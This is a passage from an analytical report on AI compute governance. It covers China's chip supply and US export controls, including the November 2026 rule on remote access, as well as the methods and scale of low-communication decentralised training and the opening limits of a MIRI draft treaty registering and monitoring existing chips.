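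Huawei's output is small by Nvidia's standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it considers very generous. Huawei's total computing power would then be 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI also expects less than 4 per cent for 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. IFP's estimate, which Feith cites, is lower, at 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026. The projected shares fall over time because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's.

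The controls on equipment and memory probably explain much of this. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and remains at a 7-nanometre process, while TSMC makes Nvidia's chips on newer processes. According to Epoch AI, the main obstacle to making more Ascend chips is now the short supply of high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, but a better design doesn't relieve the memory shortage.

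China's existing hardware could support a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or the equivalent of about 105,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 30 per cent utilisation, the Horinger data centre could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in a little over three months. It is uncertain whether Huawei's Ascend chips can reach 30 per cent in a run of that size. At 15 per cent, the run would take a little over six months.

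### Which models trained on which chips

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90 per cent had been trained on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared in January 2024. That year Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally.

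For the leading models of 2026 the evidence is a mixture of company statements, press reports and accusations.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips. DeepSeek, whose low-cost model startled investors in January 2025, is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. Both claims, reported in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, concern models still in training, so neither shows that a Chinese laboratory has already produced a leading model without American chips.

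In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had used Nvidia servers in Thailand to train its model Kimi K3. He also claimed that Moonshot had copied from American models by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports the claims but mentions no published evidence for them.

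A broader analysis by Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories carry traces of training on Blackwell chips. No rule ever allowed direct sales of Blackwells into China, so ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* concludes that the laboratories must have rented or smuggled them. Feith's account of the licensing gap suggests a third possibility, that foreign subsidiaries bought some of them openly.

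Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, judging by when American models reached the same scores on dozens of tests. The same article puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. That ratio must refer to something narrower than all the chips each country can use, because 16 times IFP's figure for China of 4.6 million H100 equivalents would be 74 million, more than have been sold worldwide. ServerNews describes it as a ratio of training compute.

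If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold difference corresponds to 21 months of growth, but Chinese models are much less than 21 months behind the leading models. National totals are a poor guide to any one model because a laboratory with less hardware can put a larger share of it into its best run. Chinese laboratories are also following a path that others have explored, which takes fewer resources. IFP cites distillation as one of the main reasons for the small gap, though China has rejected the accusation that its developers do it aggressively. All these advantages depend on having a leader to follow, which matters for any comparison with a worldwide stop, because a worldwide stop would hold the leader back as well.

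### Scattered and idle capacity

China apparently leaves some of its AI chips idle despite being short of them. Accounts since 2025 describe new data centres standing partly unused, but reliable figures for how much compute they hold are hard to find. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's industrial policy for AI, calls the allocation of AI chips among Chinese companies inefficient and counts it among the wasteful parts of that policy.

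The government has tried to pool this hardware. It is building a National Integrated Computing Network to join public and private data centres. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has brought companies and researchers together to train models on shared machines. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* warned early on that such projects could end in fragmentation and wasted investment without good coordination.

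Pooling is hard partly because the chips are so varied. The mix includes chips from ten domestic makers, by Zakaria's count, as well as several generations of Nvidia and AMD products. Each maker has its own software, and a program written for Nvidia's chips needs substantial rewriting to run on an Ascend. A network that connects data centres in different provinces can send a customer's job to whichever site is free, which is useful for inference or small training runs, but it doesn't turn those sites into one cluster for pretraining.

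According to ChinaTalk's figures from November 2026, rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute it considers usable for frontier training, which it defines as installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000. If so, at least two fifths of China's compute falls outside that definition. Those chips may well be in use, but a laboratory could not redirect them to a large pretraining run without first moving the machines.

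Rented capacity is valuable for the same reason. ChinaTalk notes that it comes in much larger clusters than domestic chips do. (In April Zakaria had written that Chinese companies probably couldn't use it for large-scale training because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. A reader objected, and the objection seems right. The chips in a training run exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the developers in China only need to send instructions and training data.)

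### The rental rule of November 2026

By 2026 renting was probably the largest foreign source of China's compute. Three data centre sites in Johor, southern Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants. Capacity in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, by ChinaTalk's count. IFP expected the rented total to rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027.

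BIS released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The central provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide" more than a set amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The duty falls on the chip sellers and the foreign data centres, so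 the Chinese customer doesn't apply for anything.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit, as do 223 of the newer B300s. A cluster just below the limit, running all year at 30 per cent utilisation, would produce about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a thirty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. The limit applies to a single site or to sites linked physically or digitally, so a company renting out chips can't avoid it just by dividing a large cluster into smaller ones.

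"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and sellers must collect evidence of who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't supply this evidence, the law presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. BIS reviews applications case by case and expects about a hundred more a year.

Unusually for an export control, the rule also applies to chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre that starts to offer Chinese companies more than the permitted amount needs authorisation, even if it bought the chips long before, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or drop them. Those that do neither risk losing access to future chips and, according to the Wall Street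 Journal, also risk fines, criminal charges and being placed on a trade blacklist. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited supplying chips to data centres that mainly served Chinese companies, which surprised companies that had acted on the opposite reading.

An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social networks use to choose what people see. According to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*, the Commerce Department doesn't consider them the same kind of security risk. The compute must be used only for these systems, which may rank, filter or suggest material but not generate it. The exemption could still be large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes that customer is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which also trains advanced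 models. Chips that select videos could later be used for a language model, and an inspector would have to look at the software to know the difference.

The rule also covers chips that might end up in China. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sales monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule further limits foreign factories' production of advanced chips to Chinese designs, and TSMC and Samsung have reportedly paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu while they work out what it allows.

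The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported. A Chinese laboratory could for now rent computing there instead, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to close this gap. The rule's legal basis could also be challenged. Before the rule came out, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie told *The Information* that the Commerce Department was widely thought to lack the power to regulate remote access. BIS presumably had that objection in mind when it framed the rule as a control on the chips and their intended use.

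### Rented chips in search of new customers

Within days, sellers were approaching possible buyers in unusual numbers and offering thousands of B300s. The president of GPU Mart, an online marketplace for AI hardware, attributed the increase to the rule. The chips had apparently been on their way to data centres that planned to rent them to Chinese companies. Mint also reports that an index of B300 rental prices from the company Liquid Compute fell from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 after the rule took effect, a drop of about 7 per cent.

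Operators turned to American customers. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance, had signed up a San Francisco AI company as a customer in September and wants American firms to make up at least 70 per cent of its customers by mid-2027. Some operators' contracts with Chinese customers already let them end the service if American rules changed. The Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai company that supplies Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase one day after the rule came into force. Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent earlier in November, after American officials raised concerns.

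This shows how quickly installed chips can be redirected to new users. The Johor clusters are already wired and powered, so an American developer can start using them as soon as it signs a contract, much as Anthropic took over Colossus 1. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million H100e for rented frontier capacity is about what Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025, but it is less than 3 per cent of the world's stock, which may be why prices fell only slightly. Most operators also had until February to act, so most of the capacity had probably not changed users when Liquid Compute recorded the lower price.

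People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their hardware into China. Smuggled chips would then replace some of the compute China had rented, and China would lose less than the rule is meant to take away. To check where chips are, the United States is increasing its export-control officers abroad from eight in 2025 to a planned 20 by the end of 2026.

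ChinaTalk estimates how many months later Chinese laboratories will reach a given level of compute because of the rule. Its headline estimate is six months, and the delay at the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops. IFP had earlier forecast that China's total compute would rise from 4.6 million H100e in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, of which 2.8 million would be rented. If Chinese companies lost all the rented capacity and replaced none of it, they would have 6 million, and their compute would grow by about 30 per cent in the year instead of 90.

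### Whether the controls worked

Feith argues that export controls worked where they were applied firmly. China has never obtained the most advanced lithography machines, Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, and the heads of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all named the shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. Chinese buyers' willingness to pay smugglers' prices also suggests that they need the chips. Feith rejects the argument that controls merely push China to build its own industry, because Beijing pursued self-reliance in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without such pressure.

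His evidence shows convincingly that the controls made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but it is less convincing about how this affected the models. Compute shortages are common in AI, and American companies also complained of them in 2026.

Sceptics of the controls point out that after four years the best Chinese models are about six months behind, and that developers elsewhere can download many of them for free. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. The controls may also speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Zhang Yi, who runs the research firm iiMedia, expects the November rule to be "an accelerator" for domestic suppliers, and Alibaba's and DeepSeek's latest plans are consistent with this. But Zhang too expects acute pressure on training in the short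 term.

The sceptics' evidence also has a weakness, because the controls left so much out. On IFP's figures, renting and smuggling supplied 46 per cent of China's compute in 2026. Renting was largely legal in practice until November, and eight officers policed smuggling worldwide. A small gap under these conditions is weak evidence of what strict controls would do. No one knows how large the gap would be without controls either. With free access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese laboratories might have drawn level or moved ahead.

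Chinese laboratories kept training models under the export controls, and one Huawei site can now, in principle, carry out a training run as large as Grok 4's. China's total compute also kept growing. Before the rental rule, IFP forecast that it would grow 1.9-fold in 2027, well below the 2.6-fold annual growth of the world's stock.

This period can't show what would happen if China's chip supply stopped completely, because it shrank but never stopped. Chinese laboratories never had to rely only on the chips they already owned, keep ageing machines running without replacements or take hardware from other industries on a large scale. They could also learn from American models, which kept improving. If every source of new and rented chips had closed at the end of 2026, China would have had about 3.6 million H100e left, on IFP's figures. A quarter of that, if anyone could bring it together, would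 perform 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about nine times the total used to train Grok 4. But if the fivefold trend had continued, the largest American training run would already have been slightly bigger than that.

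## Training over the internet on pooled hardware

A developer that can't gather enough chips in one place could try to train on chips in many places. Low-communication training makes this possible in principle, and since 2024 several startups have used it to train language models on rented servers and gaming computers in many countries. Their models are small by frontier standards, but the methods could matter if new chips were restricted, because most existing chips are outside any one developer's largest cluster.

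### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

In ordinary pretraining, groups of chips have to combine their changes to every parameter after each step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take at 60 megabits a second, a typical upload speed for a home connection. The example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 steps, and at every step each machine has to send and receive 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each:

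2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 / (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

At eight days per step, the run would take about 5,000 years. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, a home connection could handle a model of at most about 600 million parameters.

### DiLoCo step by step

The most widely used remedy comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. (The name is short for "distributed low-communication".) One round goes like this:

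1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each group trains its copy in the ordinary way for a set number of local steps, 500 in the main experiment.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives the total change over the 500 steps.
4. The groups send each other these changes and average them.
5. An "outer step" applies the average to the shared starting copy. It uses momentum, so it also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds.
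6. Every group receives the updated model and begins the next round.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θ_m is group m's copy at the end of it, and M is the number of groups, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

The simplest outer step would set the new model to θ − Δ, the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gave better results.

The main DiLoCo experiment used eight groups and a model with 150 million parameters that had already been trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower means the model predicts text better. Ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation, over the same number of steps, reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. Training on a single group for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

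More groups make the method less efficient. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with an exchange every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss, a measure of prediction error, compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
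|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | no result |

These percentages look small, but a developer needs a lot of extra compute to reduce the loss by one per cent. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need about 1.5 times as much for the same quality. That may be too high for large models. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, the 1.1 per cent gap at 2.4 billion parameters is worth only about 1.25 times the compute. On the other hand, the gap for four groups stopped shrinking between 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters, so it may not disappear at larger sizes. (The researchers also tuned the 10-billion-parameter runs less thoroughly.)

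Nobody has measured how much extra compute training across thousands of groups would require. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 groups would need six times the compute of ordinary training, but it calls this extrapolation naive. The estimate matches a 1.5-fold increase in compute for every eightfold increase in the number of groups (1.5^4.43 ≈ 6). In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues used four times as much computation with 64 groups as with 16 and saw almost no improvement in perplexity. This suggests the estimate may be optimistic, but their model was tiny, and a small model gains little from very large batches even in a single cluster.

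### Smaller and staggered exchanges

Exchanging results every 500 steps would cut the communication time in Epoch AI's example from 5,000 years to about ten. Developers have to make each exchange smaller to cut it further.

One way to send less data is to round the numbers. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) sent each change as a 4-bit number instead of a 32-bit one and found no loss of quality in models of up to about a billion parameters. This divides the data by eight and shortens the ten years to a little over one.

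Another way is to send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each participant sent 64 out of every 4,096 changes, with 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this reduces the data by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The participant's machine keeps the changes it doesn't send and adds them, slightly reduced, to the next round's changes. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction therefore grows until it is large enough to send.

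Streaming DiLoCo also staggers the exchanges by dividing the model into fragments and synchronizing them at different times. If there are two fragments and each is exchanged every 100 steps, the groups might exchange the first after steps 100 and 200, and the second after steps 150 and 250. The connection never has to carry the whole model at once. The groups also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the update when it arrives a few steps later.

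In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, these changes together let chips spend 95 per cent of their time computing with a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits a second. Ordinary training of a model with 100 billion parameters would need 300 gigabits a second, roughly a hundred times as much. But even 1 gigabit a second is 17 times the speed of a typical home upload.

Memory is a harder problem for home computers. In DiLoCo, every group needs a complete copy of the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the parameters and optimiser state take up about 1,100 gigabytes and need at least 14 H100s to hold them. The original DiLoCo needs two thirds more memory, although the streaming version keeps most of the extra data in ordinary computer memory. A participant therefore needs its own small cluster to join.

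### Splitting one model across many machines

Pluralis Research, a company that trains models on volunteers' computers, gets around the memory limit by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine receives the output of the previous layers, runs its own layers and passes the result on.

This creates a new communication problem, because the machines have to pass data on within every training step. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers. For a passage of about 4,000 tokens, each layer's output is 67 megabytes. Sending it takes about five seconds at 100 megabits a second, so one pass through all the layers takes almost three minutes, and a training run needs hundreds of thousands of passes. Pluralis therefore changed the model to restrict every layer's output to a small set of directions that all the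 layers share. A machine can then describe the output with about a hundredth of the numbers, which reduces each transfer to 0.05 seconds.

Slow connections are less of a bottleneck for larger models. If a developer doubles the width of the layers, each machine sends twice as much data but does four times as much computation, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting.

Volunteers' machines are also unreliable. In Pluralis's public run, machines dropped out so often that some averaged their results with only a tenth of their peers. The engineers let training continue after a failed exchange and corrected the differences later, because repeating every one would have taken too long.

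### Reinforcement learning with scattered generators

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet because scattered machines can generate the attempts the model learns from. The machines can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they can keep working while the new parameters arrive.

The startup Prime Intellect tried this with a 32-billion-parameter model, and anyone with suitable hardware could contribute. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) calls the run the first large-scale experiment of its kind. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts, together using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

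The logistics of training INTELLECT-2 were more convincing than the resulting model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. The paper says it isn't clear whether the decentralised method or more general problems with this kind of training caused this result. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

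### The public pretraining runs

The compute figures below use six operations per parameter for each token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| Pluralis 7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | Over 1,700 consumer graphics cards |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 groups of at least 8 B200s |
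| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards |

INTELLECT-1 showed that the basic method works across continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run that used DiLoCo with 8-bit exchanges on hardware from 30 providers on three continents. The groups trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took about eight minutes to synchronize. The model scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model trained in a cluster on twice as many tokens, scored 41.7. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's overall ability close to that of a centrally trained model from the same period with a similar amount of compute, which suggests that the method itself did little to reduce the model's ability.

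A larger run by another startup, Nous Research, went worse. Its 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, no better than guessing, when Lidin and colleagues tested it after 1.2 trillion tokens of training. They describe the project as still under way.

Training Covenant-72B took about eight times as much compute as training INTELLECT-1, but only about a thousandth as much as training Grok 4. In their March 2026 report, its developers called it the largest run of its kind. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests. After further training, its chat version solved 64 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79 per cent for the chat version of LLM360's K2.

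The Covenant groups trained for 20 minutes and then spent only 70 seconds on the exchange, so their chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. That percentage does not account for work that was discarded. Anyone could join, and some participants might send useless or copied results to collect the rewards, so a validator program checked whether participants' updates improved the model. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the run used those from 17, so about three in ten did work that had no effect on the model. Covenant AI, the company behind the run, had planned for some surplus so that a newcomer could immediately replace anyone who left.

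Covenant's participants were not hobbyists. Each of them needed at least eight B200s, a system that costs about $600,000 new.

The two Pluralis runs give a better idea of what home computers can do. The first lasted more than three weeks and had 303 active participants, many with connections slower than 100 megabits a second. Its loss stayed close to that of a centralised comparison run. But 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in three weeks is less than 9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which fewer than two H100s could deliver at 30 per cent utilisation. (The 1,700 cards probably weren't all active at once.)

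Progress since then has been fast. According to *Agora* (2026), the second run processed about 170,000 tokens a second, equal to about 15 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation, and did 16 times as much training in 40 days. It got 63 per cent as much training out of its hardware as an H100 cluster would have, and the model came close to the quality of a centrally trained reference model.

### Mixing chip types

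A pool is likely to contain different kinds of chips. Douillard and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that each group of chips can use a different kind if the groups exchange results only occasionally. In their method, DiLoCo, however, faster groups still have to wait for slower ones at the end of each round.

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that removes most of that waiting. Each group sends its changes to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can update the shared model with changes from just one group, but it waits briefly so that it can include others. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If a group fails or falls behind, the rest carry on and it catches up later.

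The researchers tested this by training a model with 2 billion parameters on eight groups, four using one generation of TPU and four using another. The slowest group was 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers artificially added a further 10 per cent of variation. When the program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. With the new method, the chips did useful work all the time, and the model's average scores on text and images stayed within a point of those it got when the program waited. Without the grace period, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7.

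A second experiment is closer still to redirecting hardware. The researchers added groups of chips for part of a run, as a company might do at night when fewer people use its services. Doubling the number of groups for half the computation shortened the run by 25 per cent, with no loss of quality. Ordinary training became no faster with the same extra chips, because moving the model to them and synchronizing over long distances took too long.

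These results are encouraging for a company with several generations of hardware, but the largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters. The two kinds of TPU also come from one designer and run the same software. Anthropic's Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs would be harder to combine, because all three would have to produce compatible updates to one model.

Consumer cards vary much more in speed. According to Snewin, a 3090 gaming card processes a batch about five times as fast as a T4, an older data-centre card. Pluralis's software therefore sends more batches to the faster machines. At first it also gave new machines work immediately to measure their speed, and slow cards that kept joining and leaving held up the whole run. The engineers solved this by putting new machines at the back of the queue.

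### Folding@home and Bitcoin as measures of scale

Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that networks of pooled hardware are unlikely to gather enough compute for it this decade.

The first half of that conclusion depends on combining methods that developers have mostly tested separately. Epoch AI starts with INTELLECT-1 and estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, and so about 64 times as much compute. Staggered exchanges might multiply compute by another four. Covenant-72B, a model seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, has since supported the first step. But the two steps together reach only about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirtieth of what Grok 4 used. A run of Grok 4's size would need faster connections or further reductions in the bandwidth required.

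For the amount of hardware that a network might attract, Epoch AI looks to Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far. Its participants lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Over 100 days that would come to

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about as much computation as was used to train GPT-4, and a twenty-fifth of that used for Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues put the project's peak at about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, with the GPUs supplying about 94 per cent of the speed. They warn against applying the total directly to AI, because training is very different work. The calculation also assumes that the project could sustain its record speed for 100 days, with none of it wasted.

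However, modern cards are faster. If 280,000 machines each contributed as much as the average machine in the Pluralis-8B run, about 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP per second, they would perform 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about an eighth of Grok 4's total. This estimate assumes that a network almost 850 times as large as the one in the Pluralis-8B run would be just as efficient, which nobody has tested.

Epoch AI's second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose mining equipment and buildings it values at about $30 billion. That is roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a training run. Bitcoin machines can't train models, but the comparison shows how much hardware a network might attract if taking part were profitable. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent startups in the field had raised only $145 million in total, enough to buy fewer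 than 6,000 H100s at $25,000 each.

The Bitcoin comparison would be much weaker under a restriction on new chips, because miners built their network by buying new machines, while the backers of an AI network would have to outbid other users for existing ones. Folding@home is the better guide for redirected compute because its participants already owned their computers. Epoch AI also mentions AI chips that stand idle for long periods, but rental prices in 2026 suggest that few did.

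Based on these comparisons, Epoch AI expects that the largest networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as fast, and that with longer runs they could do 50 to 5,000 times as much training. Multiplying Covenant-72B's training compute by 50 to 5,000 gives 2.4 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes a run of Grok 4's size. But even the top of the range is less than half of what the largest run would use at the end of 2026 if the fivefold trend had continued.

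The settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply that the network behind Covenant-72B processed about 200 million tokens every 21 minutes. That is 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, less than a four-thousandth of the speed of a frontier data centre. Epoch AI's figure of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about a three-hundredth of a frontier data centre's speed, is probably too high. Epoch AI's own range of 30 to 3,000 also fits the lower number better.

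According to Epoch AI, compute for the largest internet training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, and compute for frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. They would probably run out of willing participants first, because even room for 5,000-fold growth would be used up in less than three years at that rate. Recent growth has also been slower. Covenant-72B came 15 months after the INTELLECT-1 report and used eight times as much compute. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than frontier runs. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing.

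Epoch AI also assumes that the frontier keeps moving and that the largest companies stay out of these networks because their own data centres are more efficient. A long halt in chip production would weaken both assumptions. The frontier would slow and eventually stop, giving the networks time to catch up. Universities, businesses and smaller AI companies that could no longer buy chips would have a stronger reason to pool their clusters, and a rule that capped only large clusters would add to it. A few hundred such owners would matter more than a large number of gamers. At 30 per cent utilisation, 300 clusters of 1,000 H100e would perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, three times the total used to train Grok 4. Even if low-communication training wasted two thirds of that, they could match Grok 4's training compute. The owners would still need to agree on one model and on how to share its benefits,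 which the networks so far have had to do only on a much smaller scale.

### Companies that link their own sites

A large company that trains one model across several of its own data centres is in a much stronger position than a network of volunteers. Both rely on similar methods, but the company controls all of its chips, can choose matching ones and can pay for fast connections. Kryś and colleagues suggest calling the company's approach "distributed" training and keeping "decentralised" for hardware that many contributors pool without a central coordinator.

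Frontier developers already train models across multiple sites. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, although neither has said how far apart the sites were. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft has signed fibre-optic deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Developers spread training out mainly because it is easier to find one gigawatt of electricity in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one.

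Distance still slows communication between sites, because light in optical fibre travels at only two thirds of its speed in a vacuum and every connection along the way adds a delay. According to the article, companies wouldn't go to such trouble to build giant sites if linking smaller ones were just as efficient. Low-communication methods reduce this disadvantage. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a model of DeepSeek-V3's size needed a connection of almost 700 gigabits a second between sites to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time. With DiLoCo and an exchange every 100 steps, it needed 72 gigabits a second. A home connection is far too slow for either, but a company with its own fibre can manage the lower speed and perhaps the higher one.

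Researchers quoted by Transformer say that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over several sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, considers whether developers could use distributed hardware to avoid regulation and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

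After a stop to chip production, linking sites would let a developer use more of its fleet for one run. Eight equal sites have eight times the compute of one, which Epoch AI's penalty of 1.5 would reduce to about 5.3 times. At fivefold growth a year, that is about one year's growth. Linking two sites carries hardly any penalty but gains only about five months. A company could get this benefit only once, because after linking all its sites it would again need someone else's chips to grow.

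## A draft treaty that registers and monitors existing chips

Governments could restrict how chips are used instead of stopping their production. Such a compute cap must cover hardware already in use, because owners could break it without buying anything. The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. MIRI expects that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a fifteen-article treaty, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until developers can do so safely, which they expect may take decades.

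### The limits

The draft sets four numbers:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into a finished model. This covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as any new training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list.
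- Any group of chips above 16 H100e must be in a registered and monitored facility.

A new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee it and could act only by consensus.

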